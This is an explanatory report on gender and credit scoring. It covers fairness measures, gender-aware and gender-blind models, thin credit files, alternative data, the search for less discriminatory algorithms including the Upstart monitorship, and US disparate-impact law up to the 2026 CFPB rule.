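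The measure of discrimination compares women's and men's positive predictive values, meaning the share of approved applicants in each group who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the researchers treat this as a sign that the model is too strict with women. But the measure compares average outcomes, so the inframarginality problem applies. By this measure, the invented lender from earlier sections discriminates against women, even though adding gender to its model would not change any of its predictions.

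The change between regimes is more informative than the level, because the applicants stay the same and only the model differs. But a 2.8-fold increase could mean a rise from 0.1 to 0.28 percentage points or from 1 to 2.8. The fall in women's rejection rate is easier to interpret.

### Remedies that keep gender out of the decision

Kelley and colleagues also tested ways to help women where the law restricts the use of gender. A lender that is allowed to collect gender but not use it in decisions can rebalance the model's training data by dropping some of the men's loans (downsampling) or repeating some of the women's (upsampling). Women then make up a larger share of the training data, but the model still scores each applicant without using their gender.

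In the opening example, training the model on equal numbers of women and men would lower the predicted risk from 11.4% to 10.5%, which is still above the cutoff. If women made up three quarters of the training data, the prediction would be 9.75%, and the lender would approve everyone. It would make $2,000 on the 200 women and lose $16,000 on the 800 men. Real applicants' records vary, so the cost is usually much smaller, but rebalancing always helps men with the same records as the women it helps.

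Another option is to use gender only when choosing the model's general settings, such as how many inputs it has, and then fit the final model without it. A lender that operates in several countries can also impute gender by training a model to predict it in a country where the lender is allowed to collect it, then using the predictions in a country where it isn't. De Oliveira and Ruiz report the figures below from the early version.

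| Remedy | Change in discrimination | Change in average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling women | −2.6% | +0.04% |
| Downsampling men | −9.4% | −0.06% |
| Choosing settings with gender | −24.6% | −0.11% |
| Imputing gender | −62.1% | +0.01% |

INSEAD Knowledge gives newer figures for imputed gender, with almost 70% less discrimination and 0.15% more profit. The imputation was up to 91% accurate. If about 80% of past borrowers worldwide are men, as the article says, a lender that guessed "man" every time would be right about 80% of the time, so the imputation improves on that guess by at most about 11 percentage points.

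When a lender guesses gender from an applicant's record, a woman whose record resembles a typical man's is the most likely to be mislabeled, and the lender would then score her as a man. Imputing gender also raises the same objections as asking for it, and applicants can't see or correct the guess.

### Separate models for women and men

A model that includes gender can still miss differences in how other traits predict default for women and men. In the car-loan data, being single multiplied the odds of default by about 5.4 for men but only 2.3 for women. A simple scorecard with gender as an extra input can't capture this difference because it adds the same number of points for every woman, whether or not she is single. Separate models fitted to women and men can capture it.

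Chioda and colleagues compared a model that pooled women and men with separate models for each group at RappiCard, a Mexican card issuer owned jointly by a bank and a delivery app. None of the applicants had a conventional credit score. The researchers trained boosted trees on most of a sample of 123,042 cardholders and tested them on the rest. The pooled model had gender as an input, so the study compares two ways of using gender and does not show what happens when a lender leaves it out.

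The researchers assumed that the lender would approve anyone with a predicted default risk of 20% or less.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both models | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Rejected by both models | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Approved only by the pooled model | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Approved only by the separate model | 5.7% | 2.6% |

The separate model approved 12.3% of the women whom the pooled model rejected, and rejected 4.0% of those whom the pooled model approved. Women's approval rate rose from 54.2% to 57.7%, while men's barely changed. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.752 for the pooled model and 0.750 for the separate ones.

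Chioda and colleagues conclude that separate models identify low-risk women whom a pooled model misses. The evidence for this is weaker than the rise in approvals suggests. The separate models ranked women slightly less accurately than the pooled model did (an AUC of 0.740 versus 0.744), and the default rate among all approved borrowers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%.

Those percentages imply that the separate models approved about 300 more of the roughly 24,600 people in the test sample and had about 85 more defaults. The additional lending therefore had a net default rate of roughly 28%, above the lender's 20% limit. The calculation is rough because the figures are rounded, and chance could explain the excess over 20%, but it does not support the idea that the pooled model had been wrongly rejecting safe women. A direct test would compare actual defaults among the women on whom the pooled and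 separate models disagreed.

An earlier project involving Higgins, one of the same researchers, produced a much larger effect. MIT Technology Review's *There’s an easy way to make lending fairer for women* describes preliminary results for 20,000 low-income people in the Dominican Republic, half of them women. A model trained only on women gave 93% of the women more credit than a pooled model that included gender. According to Higgins, a pooled model learns from averages across women and men, so it underestimates how often women repay. The women-only model was more generous to women but not necessarily more accurate about them, and the article does not report how the larger loans would have performed.

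### Extra points and smaller reserves

Lenders can also build gender into an ordinary scorecard. Caire and Fernandez Vidal cite AB Bank Zambia, which gave women extra points. The right number of points depends on how much actual risk differs between women and men with the same score.

In the riskiest band of loans at TymeBank in South Africa, women's loans went bad less often than men's, by 1.1 percentage points. Correcting for this gap would mean adding about 6 points to women's scores, on a scale where a 40-point difference doubles the odds of default. In the safest band, women's loans went bad slightly more often than men's, so the same adjustment would make the scores less accurate. That reversal could be due to chance, but a lender with enough data could check it by fitting separate models for women and men.

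CGAP also suggests separate cutoffs, which can have the same effect as a gender-aware model. In the opening example, where the blind model overstates women's risk by 2.4 points, a lender could keep its blind score and approve women up to a predicted risk of 12.4%. Women and men would then face the same 10% limit on actual risk. If the lender raised women's cutoff further, or raised it at all without measuring the error, it would create a double standard.

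Mexico's 2021 rule lowers the default probability that banks assume for women when they set aside reserves, but it does not change the scores lenders give borrowers. According to Chioda and colleagues, the reduction is 4% for personal, car and durable-goods loans and 2% for payroll loans.

These are relative reductions, so a 10% default risk on a personal loan becomes 9.6%. If the bank expects to lose 90% of the balance in a default, its reserve on a $1,000 loan falls from $90 to $86.40. That makes lending to women slightly cheaper, but the rule does not require banks to approve anyone. The regulator based the rule on international evidence that women default less and have less access to credit. The adjustment is much smaller than the gap in the car-loan data, where women's default rate was 29% lower than men's.

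### Objections to using gender, and replies

In the opening example, a gender-aware lender would charge a man 22.7% and a woman 18.7%, although their incomes, debts and payment histories are identical. He can't reasonably do anything to qualify for her rate, and 88% of men with his record repay. Many people would call this a plain case of sex discrimination, regardless of the statistics on other men.

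Andreeva and Matuszyk reply that a blind model makes lower-risk borrowers subsidize higher-risk ones. In the example, women pay 3.2 points more than their risk warrants while men pay 0.8 points less, and 91% of those women would repay. With or without gender in the model, some people pay for defaults that others will cause. The subsidy argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a blind model is neutral in its effects. It is less persuasive to someone who objects to lenders singling people out by sex, because a blind lender doesn't do that even though it overcharges women.

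The statistician David Hand, whom Andreeva and Matuszyk cite, points out that no one can estimate a probability from a single person. His point responds to a related objection, that a lender should judge applicants as individuals rather than as members of a group. A lender that rejects someone for using 95% of a credit limit is also judging that person by the average behavior of a group.

People can pay down a high balance, and the balance is itself a financial strain. But gender probably predicts default only because it is associated with something the lender has not measured, such as caution or help from relatives. Without that information, a model that uses gender overestimates a cautious man's risk, and a model that leaves gender out does the same to a cautious woman. The objection to using gender is therefore strongest as an argument for better information about both of them.

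The accuracy argument also applies to race, but with very different effects. MIT Technology Review suggests that the benefits of separate models should carry over to traits other than gender. But when Coots and colleagues simulated a model that included both race and gender, Black applicants' approval rate fell and their average interest rate rose. Anyone who defends higher rates for men purely on grounds of accuracy has to explain why the same reasoning would not justify higher rates for Black borrowers.

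One possible answer is to let lenders use a trait only when doing so helps a group that lenders have historically excluded. Mexico's rule works in that direction. Supporters would then have to defend the rule to men as redress for past exclusion as well as on grounds of accuracy.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor quoted by MIT Technology Review, warns that allowing race and gender in models would let bad actors discriminate "in a way that's very hard to police". Under a ban, an examiner can start by checking whether gender is among the inputs. If the law allowed gender, the examiner would have to judge whether its weight in the model was right. A lender could influence that weight by choosing which past loans to train the model on or how to define default. For example, if a lender had approved only unusually risky women in the past, its records would seem to justify charging women more.

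Higgins replies that lenders without data on gender can't check their models for bias, so the public learns of problems only when customers complain online. Kelley and colleagues also want lenders to collect the data, at least to measure discrimination, and to be held more accountable in return. These are strong arguments for collecting gender data, but a lender can use it to test a model for bias without using it to score anyone. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) caution that fairness methods that depend on demographic data often leave out wider questions of governance and politics. In lending, those would include who holds the data and what else they may do with it.

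Selbst is also concerned about nonbinary and transgender people. A lender with one model for women and another for men has no model for a nonbinary applicant, and usually has too few past nonbinary borrowers to build one. With 200 such borrowers and a default rate of 10%, the margin of error on the estimated rate would be about 4 percentage points. A transgender applicant might get a different interest rate depending on whether the lender took their gender from a birth certificate, a current identity document or the application form.

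Letting people decline to state their gender would not solve this. Suppose the lender in the opening example used the blind estimate of 11.4% for anyone who declined. Every man would get a better rate by declining, since his rate would otherwise reflect a 12% risk, but no woman would benefit. The group that declined would soon consist almost entirely of men, and its default rate would rise to 12%. Nonbinary applicants who declined would then pay the men's rate. To offer them a lower rate, the lender would have to decide who qualified, which would mean asking for proof of gender.

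## Whether richer data or a different model narrows the gap

A lender that is not allowed to use gender to score applicants can still try to narrow the gap between women and men. It can collect information that predicts default better, or choose a different model that uses the information it already has. Most of the evidence on both approaches concerns race and income rather than gender.

### Biased scores and noisy scores

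A score is biased against a group if it overstates that group's risk on average. It is noisy if it is right on average but often wrong about individuals. If a lender knows that its score overstates women's risk by 2.4 percentage points, it can subtract 2.4 points from each woman's score, where the law allows. This doesn't reduce noise, because the errors go in both directions.

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 applicants each, one with long credit records and the other with thin files. In each group, 600 people have a 4% risk of default and 400 have a 20% risk. With long records, the model sorts everyone correctly into a safer and a riskier band. With thin files, it puts a quarter of the people at each risk level in the wrong band. The lender's cutoff is a 10% risk of default, and its profits and losses are the same as before.

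| | Long records | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, safer band | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Predicted risk, riskier band | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| Approved | 600 | 550 |
| Safe applicants denied | 0 | 150 |
| Risky applicants approved | 0 | 100 |
| Expected profit | $36,000 | $17,000 |

The score is calibrated for applicants with thin files, since people in each score band default at the predicted rate. But the lender denies a quarter of the safe applicants in this group and earns less than half as much from it.

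Noise in a credit score can also look like bias. When an imprecise score puts someone at a 10% risk, their true risk probably lies between 10% and their group's average. Members of a group with a higher average risk will therefore tend to default more often than other people with the same score. Simulations in *How Costly is Noise?* produced this pattern from noise alone, so the racial differences in default that Bakker and colleagues found among people with the same score don't prove that the scoring formula is biased.

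### Thin files and mortgage approvals

Blattner and Nelson used the credit files of 50 million Americans to find out why scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classified the bottom quarter by estimated income as low-income. To include people whom mortgage lenders had rejected, they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying.

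Researchers first tested whether the scoring method caused the gap in accuracy. They built logistic regressions, boosted trees and another tree-based model from the files of 364,979 applicants. They then tried fitting a separate model to each group and, separately, giving minority and low-income applicants more weight in training. Neither change narrowed the gap much. This result concerns noise and doesn't rule out bias, which the AUC can miss.

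The contents of people's credit files mattered more. The credit score had an AUC of 0.72 among people with one or two accounts and 0.85 among those with 10 to 14. It was also less accurate for people who had once been 90 days late on a payment (0.72) than for those with clean records (0.82). Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default.

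Such differences explained 46% to 53% of the gap in accuracy. Most of the remaining gap was among people with clean records, and adding data on payday loans did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any record.

To estimate the effect on approvals, they modeled a lender that sees a noisy credit score along with other information, such as the down payment. They estimated that the typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points and remove about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of the gain would come from approving applicants whom lenders would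 have accepted if they had known each applicant's true risk.

The same improvement would raise approvals of low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also stop approving some people who were riskier than they looked.

The estimate of one half depends on the model's assumptions, including that lenders just break even and that underlying risk follows a bell curve. It also describes what would happen if minority applicants' files were as informative as everyone else's, and a lender can't make them so by buying better software. People who can't get credit don't build up a record, so past denials help keep their files thin.

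### Thin files among women

Blattner and Nelson compared applicants by race and income, not by gender, so their estimate cannot be applied to women. Other US evidence does not clearly show that women in general have thinner credit files. In the Federal Reserve's data on single adults aged 31 to 40, the median woman had more accounts than the median man. Liu and Liang did find that scores predicted default slightly less well for women, but only among subprime borrowers.

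Women whose household credit was in a partner's name are more likely to have problems with a thin credit file, especially after a divorce or the partner's death. This may affect many more women in countries where men have done most of the borrowing.

### Data from outside the credit file

Lenders call information from outside the usual credit file "alternative data". *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) argues that such data could make a model more accurate and give disadvantaged applicants new ways to show they are creditworthy.

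The invented lender denies 400 women and 200 men whose predicted risk is 20%. Suppose bank-account records show that half of each group has an 8% risk and the other half a 32% risk. The lender can then approve 200 more women and 100 more men. The table compares this with the lottery from the earlier example on error rates, which approves 120 of the 400 women, except that here the lender doesn't deny any more men.

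| | Better data | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 800 | 720 |
| Men approved | 900 | 800 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Additional defaults | 24 | 24 |
| Change in expected profit | +$6,000 | −$12,000 |

The ratios are nearly the same, but with better data the number of people who get loans rises by 300 instead of 120, and the lender makes money on the added loans. New data can also widen the gap. If the women's household accounts were in their husbands' names, the records might be informative only about the men. The lender would then approve 900 men and still only 600 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.67.

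In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center argued that the online lender Upstart's use of data on applicants' education could penalize graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and began grouping them by graduates' average income, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024).

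Upstart also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If a college's graduates earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats them as earning 10% more than the average for all colleges. The adjustment keeps some information about individual colleges but removes the average difference between these colleges and others.

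A lender can also create the missing data by approving some applicants it would normally deny, if it can bear the losses. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner says some financial technology companies already do this.

### Whether machine learning widens gaps

A more flexible model could change a group's access to credit even if the data stayed the same. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses data on US mortgages to separate two ways this could happen. A flexible model may fit the relationship between the inputs and default more closely. It may also infer an excluded trait, such as race, from a combination of other inputs, which the paper calls triangulation.

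The first effect can harm a group even if the model cannot identify its members. In this made-up example, applicants are split equally among three levels of debt.

| Debt | Actual default rate | Best straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 1% |
| Medium | 4% | 6% |
| High | 12% | 11% |

A flexible model would predict the actual rates. That would raise the predicted risk of people with low or high debt and lower it for people with medium debt. If one group had many members with high debt and few with medium debt, switching to the flexible model would raise that group's predicted risk.

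Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from a switch to machine learning. In their simulated market, the switch also widened differences in interest rates between groups, mainly because the new model fit default risk more closely rather than because it inferred race from other inputs. Removing inputs that reveal race would therefore do little to prevent most of that increase.

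Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021), in *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring*, simulated a similar switch using the credit files of 800,000 UK borrowers, and compared groups by gender, race, health and deprivation. Machine learning was more accurate overall than the traditional model. Accuracy and error rates differed somewhat between groups under both models, and the switch made these differences neither worse nor better.

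These results are compatible, because the US study estimated whose predicted risk and interest rate would rise, while the UK study measured how accurately each model predicted default for each group. A new model could be equally accurate for women and men and still raise interest rates for one group. The UK study is more relevant to gender, and it suggests that machine learning does not make errors more unequal, but it does not show what would happen to approvals and prices.

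More complex models widened the approval gap at a digital lender in Southern Europe. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several models on 20,000 applications, of which 15.2% ended in default within a year. With a logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.734, the approval rate for a marginalized group defined by ethnicity and social position was 67% of the comparison group's. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the ratio to 58%.

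By contrast, Atif and Giudici found that tree-based models were better than logistic regression on US mortgage data, on both accuracy and their own measure of fairness. Their models predicted lenders' decisions rather than repayment, though, so the result is weaker evidence about credit scoring. The effect of machine learning seems to depend on the data and the measure, so a lender has to test for it.

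### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well but with a smaller gap between groups. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) base their case for searching for such models on "model multiplicity", the fact that many different models can predict almost equally well.

For example, a lender could deny either applicants who use most of their credit limit or those who recently changed jobs. Suppose each rule excludes 20% of applicants, of whom 16% would default, compared with 6% of the rest. The two rules are equally accurate. But if the first excludes 25% of women and 15% of men while the second excludes 20% of both, the adverse impact ratio is 0.88 under the first and 1 under the second.

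Real models have many inputs, so a lender searches in steps:

1. It measures the current model's accuracy and adverse impact ratio.
2. It builds many other candidates by changing the inputs, the model's settings or the weight given to each past loan.
3. It measures every candidate on loans that it did not use for training.
4. It plots accuracy against the ratio and discards any candidate that another one beats on both.
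5. It picks the candidate with the highest ratio among those that are accurate enough, then tests it on fresh data.

The lender can also build the goal into the training itself. Instead of choosing the model with the smallest prediction error, it minimizes

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}$$

where λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the lender will give up to reduce the gap. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. The lender needs to know or estimate the gender of past borrowers to calculate the gap, but the finished model does not need an applicant's gender.

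Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to detect differences between groups in the first model's output, and trains the first model to reduce them. Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts in training. Reject-option adjustment changes decisions near the cutoff in favor of the disadvantaged group, so the lender has to know each applicant's group and treat people differently because of it.

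The table shows a made-up search in which 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans and the lender always approves the 1,400 applicants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Candidate | AUC | Women approved | Men approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.720 | 600 | 800 | 0.75 |
| Different settings | 0.721 | 590 | 810 | 0.73 |
| Without length of credit history | 0.719 | 640 | 760 | 0.84 |
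| Without part-time work | 0.705 | 650 | 750 | 0.87 |
| Small penalty on the gap | 0.717 | 660 | 740 | 0.89 |
| Large penalty on the gap | 0.695 | 695 | 705 | 0.99 |

The lender can discard the model that omits part-time work, because the one with a small penalty is better on both measures. Its choice among the others depends on how much accuracy it will give up. If it accepts no loss, it cannot narrow the gap. If it accepts a loss of 0.001 in AUC, it can raise the ratio to 0.84, and with a loss of 0.003 it can reach 0.89.

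Lenders differ widely in how they search for fairer models. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), some participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the best. Others used less thorough methods, and several complained that regulators had given no specific guidance on testing.

To narrow a gap, lenders have traditionally looked for individual inputs to remove. Blattner, Stark and colleagues found in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that removing the inputs that seemed to drive a gap often made models much less accurate without making them fairer. Automated searches over many models did better. Atif and Giudici describe a similar finding by Hurlin and colleagues, who explain that other inputs can take the place of the one removed. Hurlin and colleagues sometimes got better results by keeping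 the fitted model and muting the input's effect on the score.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of the same type. Since no lender can try every possible model, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes that a lender stop training new ones once it can show that further searching is unlikely to reduce the gap by much.

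### Results of recent searches

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can prove no better model of a certain type exists. It searches all linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a scorecard does. If *f*₀ is the current model, the method looks for a model *f* that solves

$$\min_f \; \text{gap}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR}(f) \le \text{FNR}(f_0), \quad \text{FPR}(f) \le \text{FPR}(f_0)$$

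FNR is the share of repayers denied, FPR is the share of defaulters approved, and the gap is the difference in FNR between two groups. The two conditions prevent the method from narrowing the gap by raising either error rate overall. The researchers relaxed these conditions by half a percentage point when the current model was not linear.

Each of 18 searches on three public datasets produced a model with a smaller gap, and in 15 of them the gap was still smaller on new data. The best results came from home-equity credit data released by FICO, where the comparison was between people with thin credit files and everyone else. In one search, the gap on new data fell from 10.2 to 2.3 percentage points, but the share of defaulters approved rose from 11.6% to 12.6%.

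The results for German Credit were much worse. In the equivalent search, the gap between the groups labeled women and men fell from 6.9 to 4.7 points on new data, but the share of defaulters approved rose from 34.4% to 62.3%, so no lender would consider the new model equally good. The dataset is also small, and its group of "women" includes single men. The third dataset does record sex, but its models predict income rather than repayment. The study is therefore useful for demonstrating the method but provides little evidence about lending to women.

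Alcarva reports larger gains at the Southern European lender. Reweighing raised the adverse impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84, and its AUC of 0.765 was still higher than that of ordinary logistic regression, which had a ratio of 0.67. A lender using that regression could therefore improve both measures by switching to adversarial debiasing.

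These figures come from a single lender and do not concern gender. The AUC also doesn't measure how much money the lender would gain or lose.

### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart and its independent monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, spent years arguing over how much accuracy a lender should give up. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how the firm searched for alternative models if a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four fifths. Women were approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90, so the firm searched only for models that would help Black applicants.

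The firm tried many combinations of inputs and settings. It would not recommend a model that created a significant new gap for another group, significantly widened an existing gap, or predicted another group's risk much less accurately. It also required the alternative to perform about as well as the current model, and this requirement caused the dispute.

Upstart tests a model by dividing past loans into equal parts, training the model on all but one part, and measuring its error on the part left out. It repeats this until it has left out each part once. The figures below are invented.

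| Part left out | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 2 | 520 | 525 | 5 |
| 3 | 480 | 487 | 7 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 490 | 497 | 7 |
| Average | 500 | 506 | 6 |

Relman Colfax measured how much the current model's error varied from part to part. In this example, that variation gives the average error a standard error of about 7 points. The alternative is only 6 points worse, so the firm would accept it as performing within the current model's normal range. Upstart compared the two models on each part. The alternative is worse on every part by nearly the same amount, so Upstart would conclude that it is reliably less accurate and reject it. With Upstart's real data, the standard error was 10 points.

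Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, because loans that are hard to predict raise both models' errors. But it does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter. Because updates are costly, Upstart usually replaces a model only for an improvement of at least 1 point, which suggests that it considers smaller differences unimportant. Relman Colfax's allowance of 10 points was much larger. The firm also estimated how an alternative model would affect Upstart's business, and found that Upstart could expect to gain directly but might be hurt indirectly by the effects on its lenders and investors.

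The firm also checked whether such differences in error last. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the alternative had an unfair advantage because the firm chose which inputs to drop using data up to 2021, including the test loans.

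Relman Colfax found a model that it thought Upstart could probably have adopted, but by then Upstart had updated its own. The two sides never agreed on a standard for adopting an alternative. In its 2024 report, Relman Colfax explains that Upstart depends on money from lenders and investors who value accuracy highly. Relman Colfax replied that developers tune the current model to do well on the chosen measure, so alternatives usually do slightly worse. A lender that refuses any loss of accuracy will therefore rarely adopt one.

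Some other lenders tolerate a larger loss in predictive performance. According to the firm, a lender might accept a drop of up to 5% in a standard measure of how well scores separate defaulters from repayers, especially if it would not rebuild a model over a drop of that size. This is a sensible test of consistency, because a lender that ignores such a drop in ordinary use has little reason to reject it when the benefit is a smaller gap.

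Upstart adopted most of the firm's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It considered adversarial debiasing more effective than its older method but, citing the cost of running it, planned to use it only when the ratio was below 0.80 or the model overstated a group's risk.

### Gains that disappear on new data

A lender that tests thousands of models will probably find one that looks fairer by chance. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true adverse impact ratio of 0.80, and chance typically moves each measured ratio up or down by 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest measured ratio will be about 0.86, but that model's ratio on new applicants would still be about 0.80.

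*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that in disputes over past decisions, someone can almost always find a model that would have had a smaller gap on the same applicants. This does not show that the lender could have known this in advance, or that the model would do as well on the next set of applicants. Testing the chosen model once on data not used in the search is a good safeguard, provided the lender doesn't search again when it dislikes the result.

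Even that test can't correct for the selective labels problem. Relman Colfax points out that if Upstart's earlier models wrongly denied safe applicants, neither the current model nor the alternative could learn that those applicants would have repaid.

### Effects on other groups and on borrowers

Narrowing the gender gap can widen another gap, such as a racial one, and testing only for gender differences would not reveal this. In the made-up search above, switching to the model with the small penalty gives loans to 60 more women and 60 fewer men. If most of the men who lose out are Black, the racial gap grows.

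Individual men could also object that the lender denied them because it chose one of two almost equally accurate models. That choice is partly arbitrary either way, since the current model also denied some women whom the other would have approved. But lenders rarely tell applicants that a different model might have approved them.

Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, criticize the usual focus on equal approval rates when lenders compare alternative models. A model could raise women's approval rate while becoming worse at distinguishing women who will repay from those who won't. The adverse impact ratio would improve, but the lender might deny more women who would repay and approve more who would default. Checking accuracy separately for women and men, as Relman Colfax's conditions require, would catch this.

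Some borrowers are worse off with a loan. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas show that an alternative can meet the lender's needs and reduce the gap in approvals yet leave applicants worse off, including members of the group it was meant to help. In the lottery example, the 24 additional women who default are worse off.

The other 96 women repay and may build a better record, so the harm to those who default has to be weighed against the benefit to those who repay. The balance depends on the loan, because a default on a small loan at a moderate rate does less damage than one on a mortgage, where the borrower can lose the house. A lender can judge the effects better by tracking how many of the additional borrowers repay, as well as how many it approves.

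## What the law counts as discrimination in credit

US lenders search for less discriminatory alternatives largely because of disparate-impact law. Under this law, if a lender's model approves women less often than men, and another model would serve the lender about as well with a smaller gap, the lender could lose a lawsuit even if it never considered anyone's sex. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, concluded that the act does not allow such claims. Other US laws still allow them for mortgages and in some states, and the European Union has a similar doctrine.

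### Disparate treatment

A scoring rule that gives men ten extra points is disparate treatment on its face. If there is no such rule, a plaintiff can compare how applicants were treated, for example by showing that a loan officer asked a woman for a guarantor but did not ask a man with the same record for one.

A US lender may not use sex to predict default, even where women default less often than men with identical records and including sex would make the predictions more accurate. Congress let lenders consider age in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", but made no such exception for sex.

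Disparate treatment also includes adopting neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law-firm blog. A lender therefore breaks the law if it penalizes part-time work in order to exclude women, but not, at least under this doctrine, if it does so because it expects part-time workers to default more often. Either reason could lead to the same model, so testing the model can't show which one the lender had. An investigator would need emails, meeting notes or testimony.

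### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Disparate impact does not depend on the lender's motive. The doctrine comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for certain jobs. These rules excluded more Black than White applicants, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance.

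In lending, the argument has three steps:

1. The challenger identifies a policy and shows that it harms a protected group more than others.
2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that another policy would meet that need about as well with less harm.

The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, formerly gave the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft line. Such a rule could exclude more women than men, but the bank could probably keep it if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

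Challengers often fail at the first step for lack of data. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980), a White woman living in a mostly Black part of Atlanta objected to a credit-card scoring system that gave her ZIP code a low rating. She lost because she couldn't show how the ratings affected actual applicants. In its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision on housing, the Supreme Court also required challengers to show which policy caused the disparity, so a gap in approval rates alone is not enough. With a scoring model, that policy might be one input, the cutoff or the whole model.

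At the second step, courts have mostly asked whether the policy relates to creditworthiness. In *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank* (1997), a federal court in Illinois wrote that a lending practice must have a "manifest relationship" to the applicant's creditworthiness. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a court in Massachusetts let borrowers sue over a policy that allowed brokers and loan officers to add charges unrelated to credit risk.

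On this view, a lender could not justify charging women more because they compare fewer offers, even if doing so were profitable. This is why Coots and colleagues thought the gap in returns they found would be grounds for complaint whatever its cause. But this view comes from trial-court decisions, and the old commentary referred more broadly to a "legitimate business need". Federal regulators have at times accepted that cost and profitability could also qualify.

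For the invented lender from earlier sections, an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 would probably establish a disparity. The lender could defend its cutoff by showing that it would lose money on the applicants it denied. The case would then depend on whether a comparable alternative would narrow the gap. Approving some high-risk women by lottery would have been costly, so a court would be unlikely to consider it comparable. Using bank-account records narrowed the gap by about as much as the lottery and raised profit. Unless the records were expensive, the lender would struggle to justify refusing to use them.

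Each legal question calls for a different test.

| Legal question | Most useful test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender treat women differently because of their sex? | Regression test, or an experiment with matched applications | A gender-blind model always passes |
| Did a policy harm women more? | Adverse impact ratio or standardized mean difference | The result depends on who applies |
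| Does the policy serve a business need? | Calibration, and whether the input improves predictions of default | Repayment data cover only approved applicants |
| Would another policy do about as well? | Search for a less discriminatory alternative | Lenders and auditors disagree about how much accuracy to give up |

Outcome tests can help answer two of these questions. If marginal loans to women earn more than marginal loans to men, loan officers may be applying a stricter standard to women, which is disparate treatment. If a gender-blind model made the decisions, the same result would instead weaken the lender's claim that its scores reflect creditworthiness.

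The law has not settled what role equal error rates play in deciding whether a lender discriminates. A challenger could point out that the hypothetical lender wrongly denies women twice as often as men, but the lender would defend its cutoff as before.

Some policies take credit away from women without using a score. Virginia Miller had a supplementary card on her husband's American Express account. When he died, the company cancelled her card as a matter of policy, then promptly gave her a new one. In *Virginia F. Miller v. American Express Company* (1982), the Ninth Circuit held that Regulation B protected her, even though the policy applied to every supplementary cardholder, including widowers, siblings and children. The court relied on a rule against closing accounts because of a change in marital status, so Miller did not need statistics on how the policy affected women.

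### The 2026 federal rule

Regulation B recognized disparate-impact claims, under the name "effects test", from 1977 until 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in the Federal Register on April 22, removed the test and added a statement that the act does not recognize it. The rule took effect on July 21. The agency had received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of which opposed it.

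The same rule also narrowed Regulation B's ban on lenders discouraging applications on the basis of sex. The CFPB now applies the ban to statements of intent to discriminate, rather than to statements that merely leave a bad impression.

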